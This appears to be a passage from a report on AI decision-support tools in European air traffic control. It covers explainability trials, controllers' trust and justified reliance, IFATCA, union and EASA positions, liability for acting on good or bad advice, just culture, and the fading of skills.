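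The experts may have preferred the black box partly because it resembled tools they already knew. Brain recordings gave a slight hint of this, as the experts reacted more favourably to the storyboard than their answers suggested, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ratings are also only opinions, and a display can seem clear without improving decisions.

But the experts had practical objections that more practice might not remove. The heat map could hide other aircraft on the radar screen, and studying a storyboard could keep a controller's attention on one conflict while the rest of the sector changed. The participants had only one conflict to think about, and would have had even less time to read if they had been running a whole sector.

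### Explanations can reduce trust

Project Bluebird, the British research programme that also produced Agent Mallard, has tried explanations closer to the way controllers think. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings on Hawk, an agent that follows rules, and Falcon, an agent that optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Controllers watched each agent run a simulated sector and commented aloud on what it was doing.

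The researchers distinguish explainability (how an agent makes a decision) from interpretability (why it makes it). To support explainability, the display marked the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what a selected flight can safely do. To support interpretability, it showed Falcon's plans as lines on the map. Hawk decides only its next clearance, so the controllers had to infer any plan from its recent instructions.

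Marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was 12 knots, which closes a gap by only 1 NM every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, Hawk kept a flight on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route, and the controllers could not work out why. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret".

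The controllers often thought less of an agent when they understood it better. One said they grew more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still lose controllers' trust if it does not control traffic to their standards. They do not give the number of participants, and the controllers were watching simulated traffic for which they were not responsible. The study is good evidence of how controllers judge an agent, but not of how often their judgements would be correct.

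More transparency did not reliably increase acceptance in MAHALO or trust in ARTIMATION, and in the Bluebird sessions it sometimes gave controllers reasons for distrust. These results give little support to the assumption, common among developers, that more explanation will produce more trust. Developers often assume that it will also produce better decisions, but this remains largely untested because none of these studies compared how often controllers caught faulty advice with and without an explanation.

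### Trust and justified reliance

More trust would not necessarily be better. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is how the controller uses its advice. Reliance is justified when there are good grounds to expect the advice to be sound in the situation at hand. For example, an agent might make 1,000 proposals, 20 of them flawed, to each of three controllers.

| Controller | Proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Sound proposals rejected |
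|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Distrusts the agent and rejects 30% at random | 700 | 14 | 294 |
| Checks each proposal and can usually spot the flaws | 940 | 2 | 42 |

A survey would find that the first controller trusts the system most, yet this controller provides no protection against flawed proposals. The third accepts fewer proposals but lets through only a tenth as many flawed ones. An explanation is useful if it makes the other two controllers act more like the third, and acceptance rates alone cannot show whether it does. Extra checking also has a drawback, since the 42 sound proposals that the third controller rejects mean more work and perhaps longer flights.

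In Issue 02, EASA describes explainability as only one of several influences on trust, alongside experience, predictability and the maturity of the system. It also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. Such a warning is useful because it lowers trust when the user should rely on the system less.

Outside the laboratory, controllers' trust in a tool depends on more than what is on the screen. Procter and Rouncefield's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), based on observations of British controllers and instructors at work, found that trust also rests on training and on the informal ways colleagues share and refine what they know. A well-designed display could therefore only partly establish trust in a new tool, which would also have to become part of controllers' training and informal exchanges.

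### Predictable behaviour or reasons?

Controllers may need to know what the software will do more than why it will do it. They already work this way with pilots. A controller who clears a flight to descend wants the crew to read back the level and then fly to it, but doesn't need to know how the autopilot calculates the descent. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that lists predictable actions and the ability to redirect a partner among the basic commitments of a team. On this view, the display should show which flights the software is handling, its next clearance and the separation it predicts. The ARTIMATION experts' preference for the plain solution also supports this view.

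The main weakness of this view is that the software's plan can be clear but wrong, for example when the software has the wrong altitude for aircraft B. A controller could catch that error if the display also showed the altitude the software was using. So even a simple display should include the few facts on which a proposal depends, which are usually quicker to check than the reasoning.

Investigators and instructors also need the system's reasons. An investigator has to know whether an agent turned the wrong aircraft because of bad data, a poor rule or a gap in its training, so that the error can be prevented from happening again. Instructors need to explain to trainees when the software tends to do badly. ARTIMATION's participants thought the richer displays were better suited to training than to live work, and suggested that controllers could learn with them and later switch to a simpler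 version. Two participants warned against introducing such tools too early, in case trainees copied the software before developing their own strategies. Kent and colleagues likewise intend Agent Mallard's most detailed displays for review and training, because the detail would burden controllers during routine work.

Studying an agent's reasons off duty can also help controllers predict its behaviour on duty, which is the idea behind EASA's latent explainability. This knowledge becomes outdated when the agent's behaviour changes. A retrained model may perform better on average but handle some familiar conflicts differently, leading experienced controllers to expect the wrong action. A provider introducing a new version should therefore show controllers which situations it now handles differently, even if every test score has improved.

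## What do controllers' organisations say?

IFATCA, the worldwide federation of controllers' associations, accepts AI that helps controllers make decisions but opposes AI that makes decisions for them. It also wants controllers to help design the software. The European trade union bodies ATCEUC and ETF have concentrated on staffing and resources, and neither appears to have published a formal position on AI.

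These organisations' publications do not bind regulators or providers, but IFATCA has some influence on the rules. Marc Baumgartner, the federation's SESAR coordinator, says in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that two IFATCA representatives sat on the task force behind EASA's proposed AI specifications.

### People and software as one system

Most of IFATCA's work on AI comes from a small, mainly European working group on joint cognitive human-machine systems. In 2022 its members published the paper *Challenges from the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence in the European Air Traffic Management System*. The group's guidance material, IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), has a chapter with almost the same title and explains the theory behind the group's work.

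A joint cognitive system is a set of people and tools that designers treat as one working unit. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the idea, were interested in how well the whole unit keeps control when conditions change. On this view, the provider has to ask how many conflicts the controllers and the detector miss between them, as well as how many the detector misses on its own.

The two answers can contradict each other. In an invented example, an old detector misses 5% of conflicts, but controllers keep scanning and catch nine in ten of those, so together they miss 0.5%. A new detector misses only 1%, but controllers have come to rely on it and catch only four in ten of its misses. Together they miss 0.6%, although the new detector alone misses a fifth as many conflicts as the old one.

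IFATCA contrasts this approach with substitution, where designers give a task to a machine and assume that the rest of the job stays the same. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. IFATCA calls this the "left-over" strategy. In air traffic control, software might resolve every routine crossing between level flights and leave controllers with the thunderstorms, the emergencies and the software's own failures. They would have to handle the hardest situations with little recent practice.

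IFATCA instead prefers amplification, in which technology strengthens what controllers already do. In a crossing conflict, for example, technology could better predict the distance between the two aircraft, while the controller still chooses the remedy. The idea dates back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts recommended that people in a future air traffic control system have active roles.

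IFATCA's objection to substitution also applies to Europe's official ATM Master Plan, in which SESAR JU expects people to concentrate on tasks or situations "too complex for automation to handle". SESAR JU calls this teaming, but the division of work is close to the one Bainbridge criticised.

The working group goes further and advises against using automation levels at all. Its main example is an older SESAR scale that ends in full automation, which in IFATCA's view makes removing the human the goal. This is a fair criticism of that scale, but regulators still need to decide how much evidence a system requires, and EASA's levels help them do it. The joint view is more useful as an addition to the levels than as a replacement, because two tools at the same level can have very different effects on the people who use them.

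Testing a detector together with the controllers who use it is also harder than testing it alone. A developer can run a detector on 30,000 recorded conflicts overnight, but testing it with controllers takes many hours in a simulator, and the rare failures that matter most would hardly ever occur unless the researchers staged them. IFATCA accepts that its own framework for introducing new technology still needs validation.

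### Fifty challenges

In the guidance, IFATCA lists 50 challenges that AI would bring to European ATM, and considers those facing controllers the most critical. The group compiled the list from discussions about AI projects, documents by EASA, EUROCONTROL and CANSO (the service providers' association), published research and its members' own experience. It kept only challenges that most European providers share. Most entries in this expert checklist are a single line, and the group did not estimate how likely or serious each challenge is.

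**Controllers (15 challenges).** Many of these concern controllers' attention. Controllers have to stay aware of the traffic and able to intervene, but new tools give them more to keep track of. Software may behave in ways they don't expect, or require awkward extra steps when they are busiest. If it takes over routine work, they gain time in heavy traffic but may become bored and less vigilant in light traffic. When it fails, they have to take over whatever it was doing.

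Controllers would also need new knowledge and skills, including an understanding of how the AI works, how and why it fails, and how to adapt when it does. Their existing skills could fade, and new, unforeseen kinds of error could appear.

AI could also disturb teamwork. Controllers have established ways of coordinating with each other and with flight crews, and of coping together when things go wrong. Many of these habits are local, so a tool that suits one control room may not suit another. Finally, controllers have to accept their new roles. Some may have to relocate, and some may resist because they "could legitimately fear for their jobs".

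**Operations (7).** AI would link more processes together, so an error in one could spread further. Control centres would have to coordinate their procedures with each other and with EUROCONTROL's network manager. Existing concepts of operations may not fit, and providers would have to write new ones. Developers must make trained models explainable, and decide which functions the software should perform and how to make its workings visible. They also have to integrate the software with the work of controllers, pilots and aerodromes. Lines of communication and authority may change. For example, if a supervisor and the software recommend different sector configurations, staff need to know which recommendation to follow.

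**Technology (8).** Trained models depend heavily on their data. They are also subject to the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million combinations to consider, and doing the same with eight variables gives 100 million.

Towers, approach units and en-route centres need different solutions, and a model built for one en-route centre may not work at another. Countries may find it difficult to share AI infrastructure. Developers also have to keep the data on controllers' screens consistent, provide backups for failures, and find reliable ways to base decisions on faint early signs of trouble.

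**Service providers (10).** AI would force providers to reorganise, and it raises questions of insurance and liability. Early adopters' first choice of technology may limit their later choices. The savings are uncertain, and stronger cybersecurity is expensive. Providers must define where each service begins and ends and how to keep it running without interruption. New technology can also disrupt how staff learn from each other. The last two entries are recommendations to use simulation and training to send controllers' feedback to developers, and to introduce new working methods gradually.

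**Politics and regulation (10).** European ATM is fragmented, AI products are new and hard to certify, and traditional development assurance does not suit machine learning. Several other entries concern data that cross borders. If a data centre in one country supplies the software that controllers in another use to separate aircraft, the two states have to settle who is sovereign over what, how the law distinguishes the data supplier from the control service, where the backup centre is, and how they share risks and charges. Europe also needs a common policy on ethics, public acceptance, and rules that divide responsibilities between the AI and its operator.

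The Expert Group on the Human Dimension, which advises the European Commission, recommended that SESAR develop AI-based tools to support staff working under such arrangements. The group wanted the tools to give staff a shared understanding of the traffic and balanced workloads (EGHD, 2022).

### How the challenges could combine

IFATCA explains in more detail three ways these challenges could affect safety. The first is about how controllers balance efficiency and thoroughness throughout the day. Extra checking is usually safer, but in an emergency a quick decision can be safer. A tool that demands more checks or encourages fewer would upset this balance, which controllers now adjust by experience.

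Solving one party's problem can also create a problem for another. Flying around a thunderstorm makes a crew's own flight safer but adds conflicts for the controller. IFATCA cites research by Corver and Grote (2016), which found that en-route controllers sometimes deliberately accept more uncertainty to give others flexibility. An agent that minimised conflicts in its own sector might refuse crews' requests to fly around a storm, leaving them closer to it.

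The third concern is that AI in cockpits and on the ground could produce traffic patterns that are hard to anticipate. For instance, a cockpit tool might advise a crew to request a higher level to avoid a conflict just as the controller's tool proposes a turn for the same reason. Either change would work alone, but both together could bring the plane close to a third aircraft.

These are good reasons to test tools together, and in bad weather as well as on calm days. The problems may still be solvable. IFATCA itself mentions adaptive software as a possible remedy for boredom. Such software takes on more work when traffic is heavy and hands it back to controllers when traffic is light.

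### A part in design

IFATCA also proposes a process for introducing new technology. Take the tool from the previous section that suggests a 5-degree turn.

First, the provider asks whether it is solving the right problem with the right tool, how much control the tool leaves to the controller, and how it will deal with surprises. Next, a team rates the tool's effect on each of the ten competencies that ICAO defines for controllers, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The team might give the tool +1 for conflict resolution, but −1 for situational awareness because controllers scan less, and −1 for teamwork because the executive consults the planner less often.

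A human-factors specialist then studies how controllers actually do the work, including how they improvise and catch errors. Finally, the provider tests the tool on realistic traffic, building up to heavy workload and bad weather, before using it live.

The working group warns that controllers who oppose a tool may rate it unfairly, and that users "will not always tell you the full story". It therefore recommends combining workshops, observation and simulation. The ratings also should not simply be added up, because a tool that scores +2 for workload and −2 for handling emergencies is not neutral.

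Controllers think that ATM projects neglect the people who will use the results, and EGHD (2022) agrees. Its expert opinion found that changes in ATM do not adequately take human requirements into account, although EUROCONTROL had introduced a method for doing so in the late 1990s. According to CORDIS, controllers who took part in the MAHALO experiments also stressed that developers should take their needs and opinions into account.

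IFATCA's officers made the same case at Airspace World, an industry event in Lisbon in May 2026. IFATCA (2026) reports that Trish Gilbert, its executive vice-president for professional matters, expected controllers to adopt tools more readily if they had helped shape them. Baumgartner wanted the industry to change the order of its work by defining liability before certifying tools, establishing trust before applying performance measures, and settling the human's role before automating human functions.

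Baumgartner notes that successive Master Plans since 2012 have left the controller's future role ambiguous, with possibilities ranging from disappearing completely to being an essential member of a human-AI team. He also rejects the common belief that controllers oppose all change. He says they have seen decades of promised tools that seldom performed as advertised.

### What counts as IFATCA policy

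IFATCA's member associations adopt policies at its annual conference, but many of the texts that circulate under its name do not have that status.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| AAS 1.20, on AI and machine learning | Policy |
| WC 10.2.5, on automation and human factors | Policy, with origins in 1991 |
| TRNG 9.2.5, on training for automation | Policy, with origins in 1979 |
| AAS 1.23, on licensing controllers by system | Provisional policy |
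| Review of the automation policies (2024) | Working paper that proposes amendments |
| Guidance material (2024) | Guidance; conference received it as information |
| Summary points (2025) | Information paper |
| Working group's report (2026) | Information paper |

The most important of these texts for AI is AAS 1.20, in IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024). Under the first of its two sentences, providers should use AI only to support decisions, and AI "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO". In EASA's terms, this allows Level 1 and perhaps the version of Level 2A in which the controller approves each clearance before it is issued. It rules out agents that issue clearances without approval, even under supervision. The federation's policy therefore sets a fairly clear limit on automation, even though the working group rejects automation levels.

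The second sentence has attracted less notice but could cost providers more. Under it, the controller responsible for decisions should always be able to manage the traffic safely if a tool fails. Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft at once without a tool and 15 with it, and the tool fails when 15 are in the sector. The provider could limit the sector to 12 at all times, but then the tool would add no capacity. Otherwise the provider must show that the controller can cope with 15 until some have left, or install an independent backup. The policy therefore limits how far a provider can rely on AI to handle more traffic with the same staff, or the same traffic with fewer staff.

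The older policy on automation already contains part of the joint view. It opposes any increase in total workload without proof that people and automated systems can handle it safely together. It also protects controllers from liability in certain cases, and IFATCA (2025) returns to liability in a later working paper.

The 2024 review proposed mostly small changes, though two matter. One would require training in automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year. The other would no longer require designers to enhance controllers' job satisfaction, only to take it into account. The reviewers thought controllers already enjoyed their work and that new automation was more likely to reduce their satisfaction than to improve it.

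IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2025) ends with a list headed "(Policy) Statement", which the group wrote for IFATCA's representatives to use in debates. The group explains that it made no policy proposals because another committee was reviewing the existing policies. Most points on the list are general, such as thorough testing, comprehensive training and global standards. One more surprising point is that everyone involved in a design should discuss whether the AI or the controller is in control, although AAS 1.20 and the guidance had already put the controller in control.

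IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) identifies two main uses for AI in air traffic control: making better predictions from large amounts of data, and processing voice and images. The working group suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in the core tasks of separating aircraft and handling them efficiently. It also sees a security problem, because many ATM systems are closed to the outside and software that needs regular training and updates requires more connections.

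The group wants any new tool that adds workload to tangibly improve safety and resilience, and does not accept higher throughput or shorter delays as enough. It suggests judging tools by whether they help controllers respond to events, notice what matters, anticipate what is coming and learn from what has happened. It describes the law less exactly, saying that aviation must comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules, when those rules reach ATM only through aviation regulations.

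### The unions

In May 2024, ATCEUC had 33 member unions, representing more than 14,000 controllers and the engineers and technicians who maintain ATM systems. It describes its representatives as operational staff who work for it unpaid in their free time.

The closest thing to an ATCEUC view on AI comes from Philippe Useo, a controller who represented the organisation at a SESAR event where teenagers questioned experts about the profession. In ATC Network's *Air traffic control*, Useo said people would still be needed because AI is "a real dummy" in situations that are new to it. Useo also expected automation to change the job drastically, but called this progress and was more enthusiastic than afraid. These informal remarks do not commit ATCEUC's member unions.

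Useo's argument depends on what AI can do, which changes quickly. It would last longer if it were about proof, because even if an agent copes well with new situations, its developer has to show this for situations nobody has thought to test. The same article states that European air traffic regulations require AI to be under human control at all times. This overstates the law, since there is no AI-specific aviation regulation yet.

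The unions' formal statements have been about resources. ATCEUC (2024) called on European states to protect the sector and fund it sufficiently, and warned of heavy financial penalties if the sector missed its performance targets. *Rising Traffic Demands Binding Safety Targets and Urgent Investment in ATM Staff*, from the transport workers' federation ETF, criticised EU policies that demand "more with less". These demands are not about AI, but they are relevant to how providers would use it. A provider under pressure to cut costs has a reason to use a new tool instead of recruiting, and binding safety targets would make that harder to justify.

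ATCEUC takes part in EASA's rulemaking. When EASA proposed in 2021 to simplify the categories on controllers' licences, the unions supported closer alignment with international rules but wanted the training for each category to stay mandatory. They also urged EASA to study the effects on human performance. If they take the same approach to AI, they will probably ask for evidence about controllers' performance before the rules change.

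Both union bodies also negotiate with employers at European level. The two sides have produced a "toolbox" for good social dialogue in ATM. CESI's *ATCEUC and ETF pursue campaign to maintain the right to strike* presents it as a way to handle conflicts between workers and employers. That dialogue could cover new technology, since it affects rosters, job content and where people work.

### Agreement and disagreement with EASA

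IFATCA and EASA agree on more than the debate about replacing controllers might suggest.

| Question | EASA's guidance | IFATCA |
|---|---|---|
| May software decide and act? | Yes, under supervision at Level 2B; the 2026 draft goes further | No, it may only support the controller's decision |
| Should controllers help design it? | Yes, from planning to approval | Yes, starting with whether the tool is needed |
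| Must users be able to understand it? | Yes, with specific objectives from Level 1B | Yes, and developers should plan for this early |
| What if it fails? | The system needs a safe response, and users need training | The controller must still be able to manage the traffic |
| Who is accountable? | The end user, throughout Level 2 | Everyone with real control over the system, including designers and regulators |

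On design, EASA and IFATCA differ mainly over when controllers are involved and how much influence they have. IFATCA wants controllers to share in the design itself. EASA wants developers to document how users' representatives took part, but a developer could record controllers' objections and then overrule them.

The disagreement over who decides is much deeper, because IFATCA's policy rules out Level 2B whatever the evidence. A fixed limit is simple to apply and protects controllers' involvement, but it could exclude a system that trials had shown to be safer than current practice. IFATCA's case would be stronger if it stated what evidence might lead it to reconsider.

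Licensing could become another dispute. SESAR JU expects future controllers to qualify on a system instead of on particular sectors. IFATCA's provisional policy AAS 1.23 opposes licensing controllers solely on the systems they use (quoted in IFATCA, 2025). The policy fits IFATCA's wider argument, because knowledge of local traffic and terrain matters most when a tool fails. But it would make it harder for providers to move controllers to where there are staff shortages.

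The unions and IFATCA could also disagree with each other. A tool that left controllers in charge but let each of them handle more flights might satisfy IFATCA but leave a union worried about future recruitment.

### The providers' reply

Service providers argue that Europe needs the capacity that AI could provide. In *Emerging Technologies for Future Skies* (2021), their association, CANSO, expected AI to help with growing traffic, new kinds of aircraft and aviation's environmental impact. It considered the essential question to be when, not whether, AI would come into use. The record traffic and staff shortages of summer 2026 have strengthened the argument about capacity.

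The providers do not publicly ask to remove the controller. CANSO has since written that a controller will in general always be involved and have the final decision, which is close to IFATCA's policy. ATC Network's *European partners deliver first FLY AI report* lists both organisations as contributors to that report. The action plan in EUROCONTROL's *Fly AI report* (2020) included a "Joint Human Machine System" two years before IFATCA's working group began.

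Controllers' organisations remain suspicious despite the shared language. When CANSO presented its concept for a "Complete Air Traffic Control System" to ICAO's Assembly in 2025, IFATCA congratulated CANSO on the work but insisted that technology should enhance people's capabilities and never replace people.

Providers may have to take the final decision away from controllers to get the largest gains in capacity. Suppose, as an invented example, that finding and resolving conflicts takes 40% of a controller's effort for each flight. A support tool that halves this work would reduce the total effort by 20%, so the controller could handle 25% more flights. An agent that did all of it without supervision would reduce the effort by 40%, allowing 67% more flights. Supervising the agent would use up part of this gain, but a provider might still eventually want AI to do more than advise.

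Existing tools fall far short of either figure. If productivity rose by the 1.6% to 5.6% that SESAR JU estimates, a centre with 200 en-route controllers would gain the equivalent of about 3 to 11 more. That would help during a shortage, but it would not replace a recruitment programme.

IFATCA doubts that even a large efficiency gain would give controllers much relief. Its guidance cites Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use every improvement to work faster or do more. If a tool saves a controller 20% of the effort and the provider then adds 25% more flights, the controller is as busy as before and has more aircraft to look after when something goes wrong. IFATCA also expects costs to move into areas such as cybersecurity and training instead of falling, but it gives no figures.

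Providers can answer that the extra flights are the reason for buying the tool, and that passengers benefit from shorter delays. One possible compromise is to introduce a tool without raising the sector's capacity at first, measure how controllers perform both when it works and when it fails, and then add traffic in small steps. Airlines would wait longer for the benefit, but controllers would have evidence that the extra flights had not used up their safety margin.

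## Who is liable, and how do controllers keep their skills?

European law has no special rule on liability when a controller follows bad advice from an AI tool. The manufacturer may be liable under product liability law, but national courts decide most questions about the liability of the controller, the service provider and the state. Much depends on what the controller could have known at the time. Skill matters too, because a controller who seldom resolves conflicts by hand is less likely to recognise bad advice and less able to take over when the tool fails.

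### The controller accepts bad advice

In another version of the crossing conflict between aircraft A and B, the wind is strong. Seven minutes before the aircraft are due to be closest, the tool proposes turning B by 5 degrees and predicts a separation of 6.8 NM. The controller accepts at once and B turns, but the aircraft pass only 4.2 NM apart. Nobody is hurt. Investigators find that the wind was 130 knots. The manufacturer had declared that the tool worked in winds of up to 150 knots, although its training data included no winds above 95 knots.

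The controller's screen showed the two flights, the proposal and the predicted distance, but not the gap in the data, so accepting the turn was reasonable. It is less clear whether the controller acted reasonably afterwards. B flew for several minutes after the turn, and in that time a conventional tool might have shown that the separation would be too small. An investigator would want to know whether the controller kept checking, and whether the other traffic left time to do so.

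| Party | What it could have known | Where it may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its data contained no winds above 95 knots | It declared a range it had not tested |
| Service provider | The manufacturer's test results and its own monitoring | It left the tool on in strong winds, or gave controllers no warning |
| Authority | The provider's safety assessment, if it reviewed the change | It approved the change without noticing the gap |
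| Controller | The traffic, the proposal and B's progress after the turn | They did not check B again, or saw the problem and did not act |

In its 2026 report, IFATCA's working group argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for errors in opaque automation whose design and testing they could not influence. That seems right for the missing wind data, but it does not excuse a controller who saw the gap closing and did nothing. Under EASA's guidance the end user remains accountable, but the guidance does not bind a court.

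### The controller rejects good advice

Now suppose the wind is light. The controller believes B will pass safely behind A, dismisses the proposed turn and attends to another flight. A and B pass 3.3 NM apart, as the tool predicted they would without the turn.

This looks worse for the controller, because the recording includes both the correct answer and the controller dismissing it. IFATCA's legal committee considers such a case in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) and assumes that in reality the controller "will most certainly bear the liability", even if using the advice was optional.

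But liability should also depend on why the controller dismissed the proposal. If the tool had proposed needless turns at eight of the last ten similar crossings, a careful controller might have dismissed this one too. The provider could have found those false alarms in its own monitoring, and the manufacturer may have set the warning threshold badly. If the tool had a good record and the controller dismissed the proposal without looking at it, most of the fault would be the controller's.

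Treating the two cases differently would also be dangerous. If employers and courts excused controllers who follow advice and blamed those who reject it, controllers would have a personal reason to accept everything. If they did, all 20 flawed proposals in the earlier example of 1,000 would reach the pilots. It would be fairer to judge both cases by whether the decision was reasonable given the information and time the controller had.

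IFATCA points out that EASA, in its guidance on human-AI teaming, wants such systems to be able to detect a user's poor decision in a time-critical situation, and then alert and assist the user. In the reversed scenario, a second alert might have prevented the loss of separation, but if the controller had dismissed it too, that alert would have become further evidence against them.

### What IFATCA proposed in 2025

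The committee says liability may move from the people who operate a system to the companies that supply it. A court would then look for a defect in the product instead of carelessness by the controller, and would need different evidence. The committee also worries about gaps in accountability. When an outside company writes the algorithm and the provider vouches for its safety, it is hard to establish who is responsible for making sure the algorithm is correct. The committee adds that blaming the programmers would not change how the controller feels about an accident.

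IFATCA's committee therefore wants clear rules on what each party is accountable for at every stage of using an AI tool. Until those rules exist, it thinks controllers should be free not to use the tool. That would give providers a strong reason to settle accountability early, because if a sector's capacity depends on the tool, a single controller who declines to use it could force the provider to reduce traffic.

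The paper quotes a longer version of IFATCA's AI policy, AAS 1.20, than the two sentences in the 2024 review. Under one additional sentence, a controller's responsibility should decrease in proportion to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. These two measures can conflict. For example, software that sends clearances by itself is highly automated, but the controller may still be able to intervene in every one.

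An older policy, which IFATCA reviewed in 2024, goes further. It would free controllers from liability for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check, and for any loss of separation due to a "resolution advisory" from an automated system. That term usually means an instruction to pilots from their aircraft's collision avoidance system, but the 2025 paper applies it to advice for controllers. On that broader reading, the policy would protect a controller who accepted the bad turn, even if they then watched the separation shrink and did nothing, but not one who rejected good advice. The committee acknowledges that the state and its legal system ultimately decide who is responsible.

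It proposed adding only one sentence to AAS 1.20, requiring that controllers know their roles and duties when they use AI and that "decision-making accountability is clearly delineated". The sentence does not specify who should be accountable. It is unclear whether the proposal became policy. NìRìada (2025), in *IFATCA 64TH Annual Conference*, reports that members accepted policies on positive safety culture and just culture, but does not mention the AI proposal. Baumgartner later called the failure to address liability perhaps the "biggest elephant in the room" in the debate about the future of ATM.

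### Just culture and opaque advice

Just culture is the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes, but should be for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. It exists mainly because safety depends on reports from the people who do the work. If the controller in the first scenario expects a penalty, they may not report that the tool misjudged the wind, and a colleague could run into the same problem the next day.

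The EU definition of just culture, in Regulation 376/2014 on the reporting of aviation occurrences, protects people's actions, omissions and decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training". The regulation limits what employers and authorities may do with a report, but national criminal law still applies.

Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI blurs the line between honest mistakes and negligence in two ways. The first is opacity. They imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion that a neural network cannot explain. If the controller follows it and something goes wrong, it is hard to judge whether the controller was careless, because neither the controller nor the investigator can see the reasoning behind the suggestion.

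Their second concern is that controllers receive no formal training in how neural networks work or fail. Almost anything controllers do with such a tool is therefore commensurate with their training, so responsibility moves to the organisation that gave them the tool. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that the "black box" appears to be an organisational responsibility, and that aviation will need to consider redefining just culture.

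The first point is convincing, but the second suggests that the existing definition already works quite well, because it protects an untrained controller and directs attention to the employer. The harder problem is that gross negligence is normally judged against what competent colleagues do, and a new tool has no established practice. Clear instructions from the provider would help more than a new definition. For example, if the provider told controllers to recheck the predicted separation one minute after every turn the tool proposes, an investigator could judge the first scenario more easily.

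Baumgartner and Malakis also worry that AI systems change their behaviour as they learn. This is less of a concern under EASA's proposed specifications, which do not allow systems to keep learning in service.

### What European law settles

The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act sets safety requirements but does not create a general right to compensation. The main EU-wide liability rules are therefore those on defective products.

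Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. Tools in service before that date stay under the 1985 law, which does not mention software.

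Two provisions matter particularly for air traffic control. A manufacturer must fully compensate the victim of a defect even if someone else, such as a controller, also made a mistake. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. This might include a provider that retrains a model on its own.

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury and certain damage to their property or data. It would not apply to either scenario as described here, because nobody was hurt, and an airline could not use it to recover the cost of a damaged aircraft. After a real accident, passengers would usually claim first from the airline under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. The airline could then try to recover money from the provider or the manufacturer.

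National law decides most of the rest, including:

- whether the provider was negligent, and whether the state has to pay for its mistakes
- whether anyone can sue or prosecute the controller personally
- when a regulator is liable for a poor approval
- how those who have to pay divide the cost among themselves

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows how complicated liability can become. In July 2002 two aircraft collided in German airspace controlled by Skyguide, the Swiss provider, killing 71 people. The controller was working alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the conflict alert system. He told one crew to descend while their collision avoidance system was issuing an instruction to climb, and the crew followed the controller. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable for Skyguide's errors. The following year a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers, who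 had not spoken to either aircraft, of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees.

EASA's proposed AI specifications could help a court work out what a careful developer or provider should have done, though they cannot determine who pays. Baumgartner sees them as a first approach to thinking about liability in ATM.

### How quickly do skills fade?

When the tool fails, the controller has to find and resolve the conflicts it was handling. Some of that skill is what IFATCA calls tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice, unlike explicit knowledge such as rules and procedures. A tool that resolves most conflicts removes much of that practice.

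In a hypothetical example, a controller who resolves 5 conflicts an hour, for 5 hours a day on 180 days a year, resolves 4,500 a year. If a tool takes over 90% of them, the controller is left with 450. If those are the hardest ones, the controller may get almost no practice with ordinary crossings.

Controllers do not yet have years of experience with tools of this kind, so the closest measurements come from other professions. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and handle the aircraft, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for air traffic control, where nearly all the work is mental.

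Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months on either side of the change. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

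Neither study shows how fast a controller would lose skill, but both show why a provider should measure it. IFATCA's 2025 paper cites only a survey that asked for opinions and did not test skill. In it, 78% of respondents agreed that extensive use of AI tools could limit their creativity or productivity. The federation's legal committee planned a separate study of de-skilling for 2026 but did not complete it, according to Field's *Professional and Legal Committee (PLC) Chair Report* (2026). The committee may take it up again in its next programme.

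IFATCA compares AI with the arrival of radar and accepts that some skills may stop being important, although it finds it hard to say which. One reasonable test of whether a skill still matters is whether anyone will need it when the tool fails. Controllers clearly still need to be able to resolve conflicts as long as they are the backup.

### What the rules require

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA asks developers to assess the risk that users will lose skills, and to reduce it by analysing training needs and providing the training. The objective is sensible, but it is not binding and sets no limit on how much skill a user may lose.

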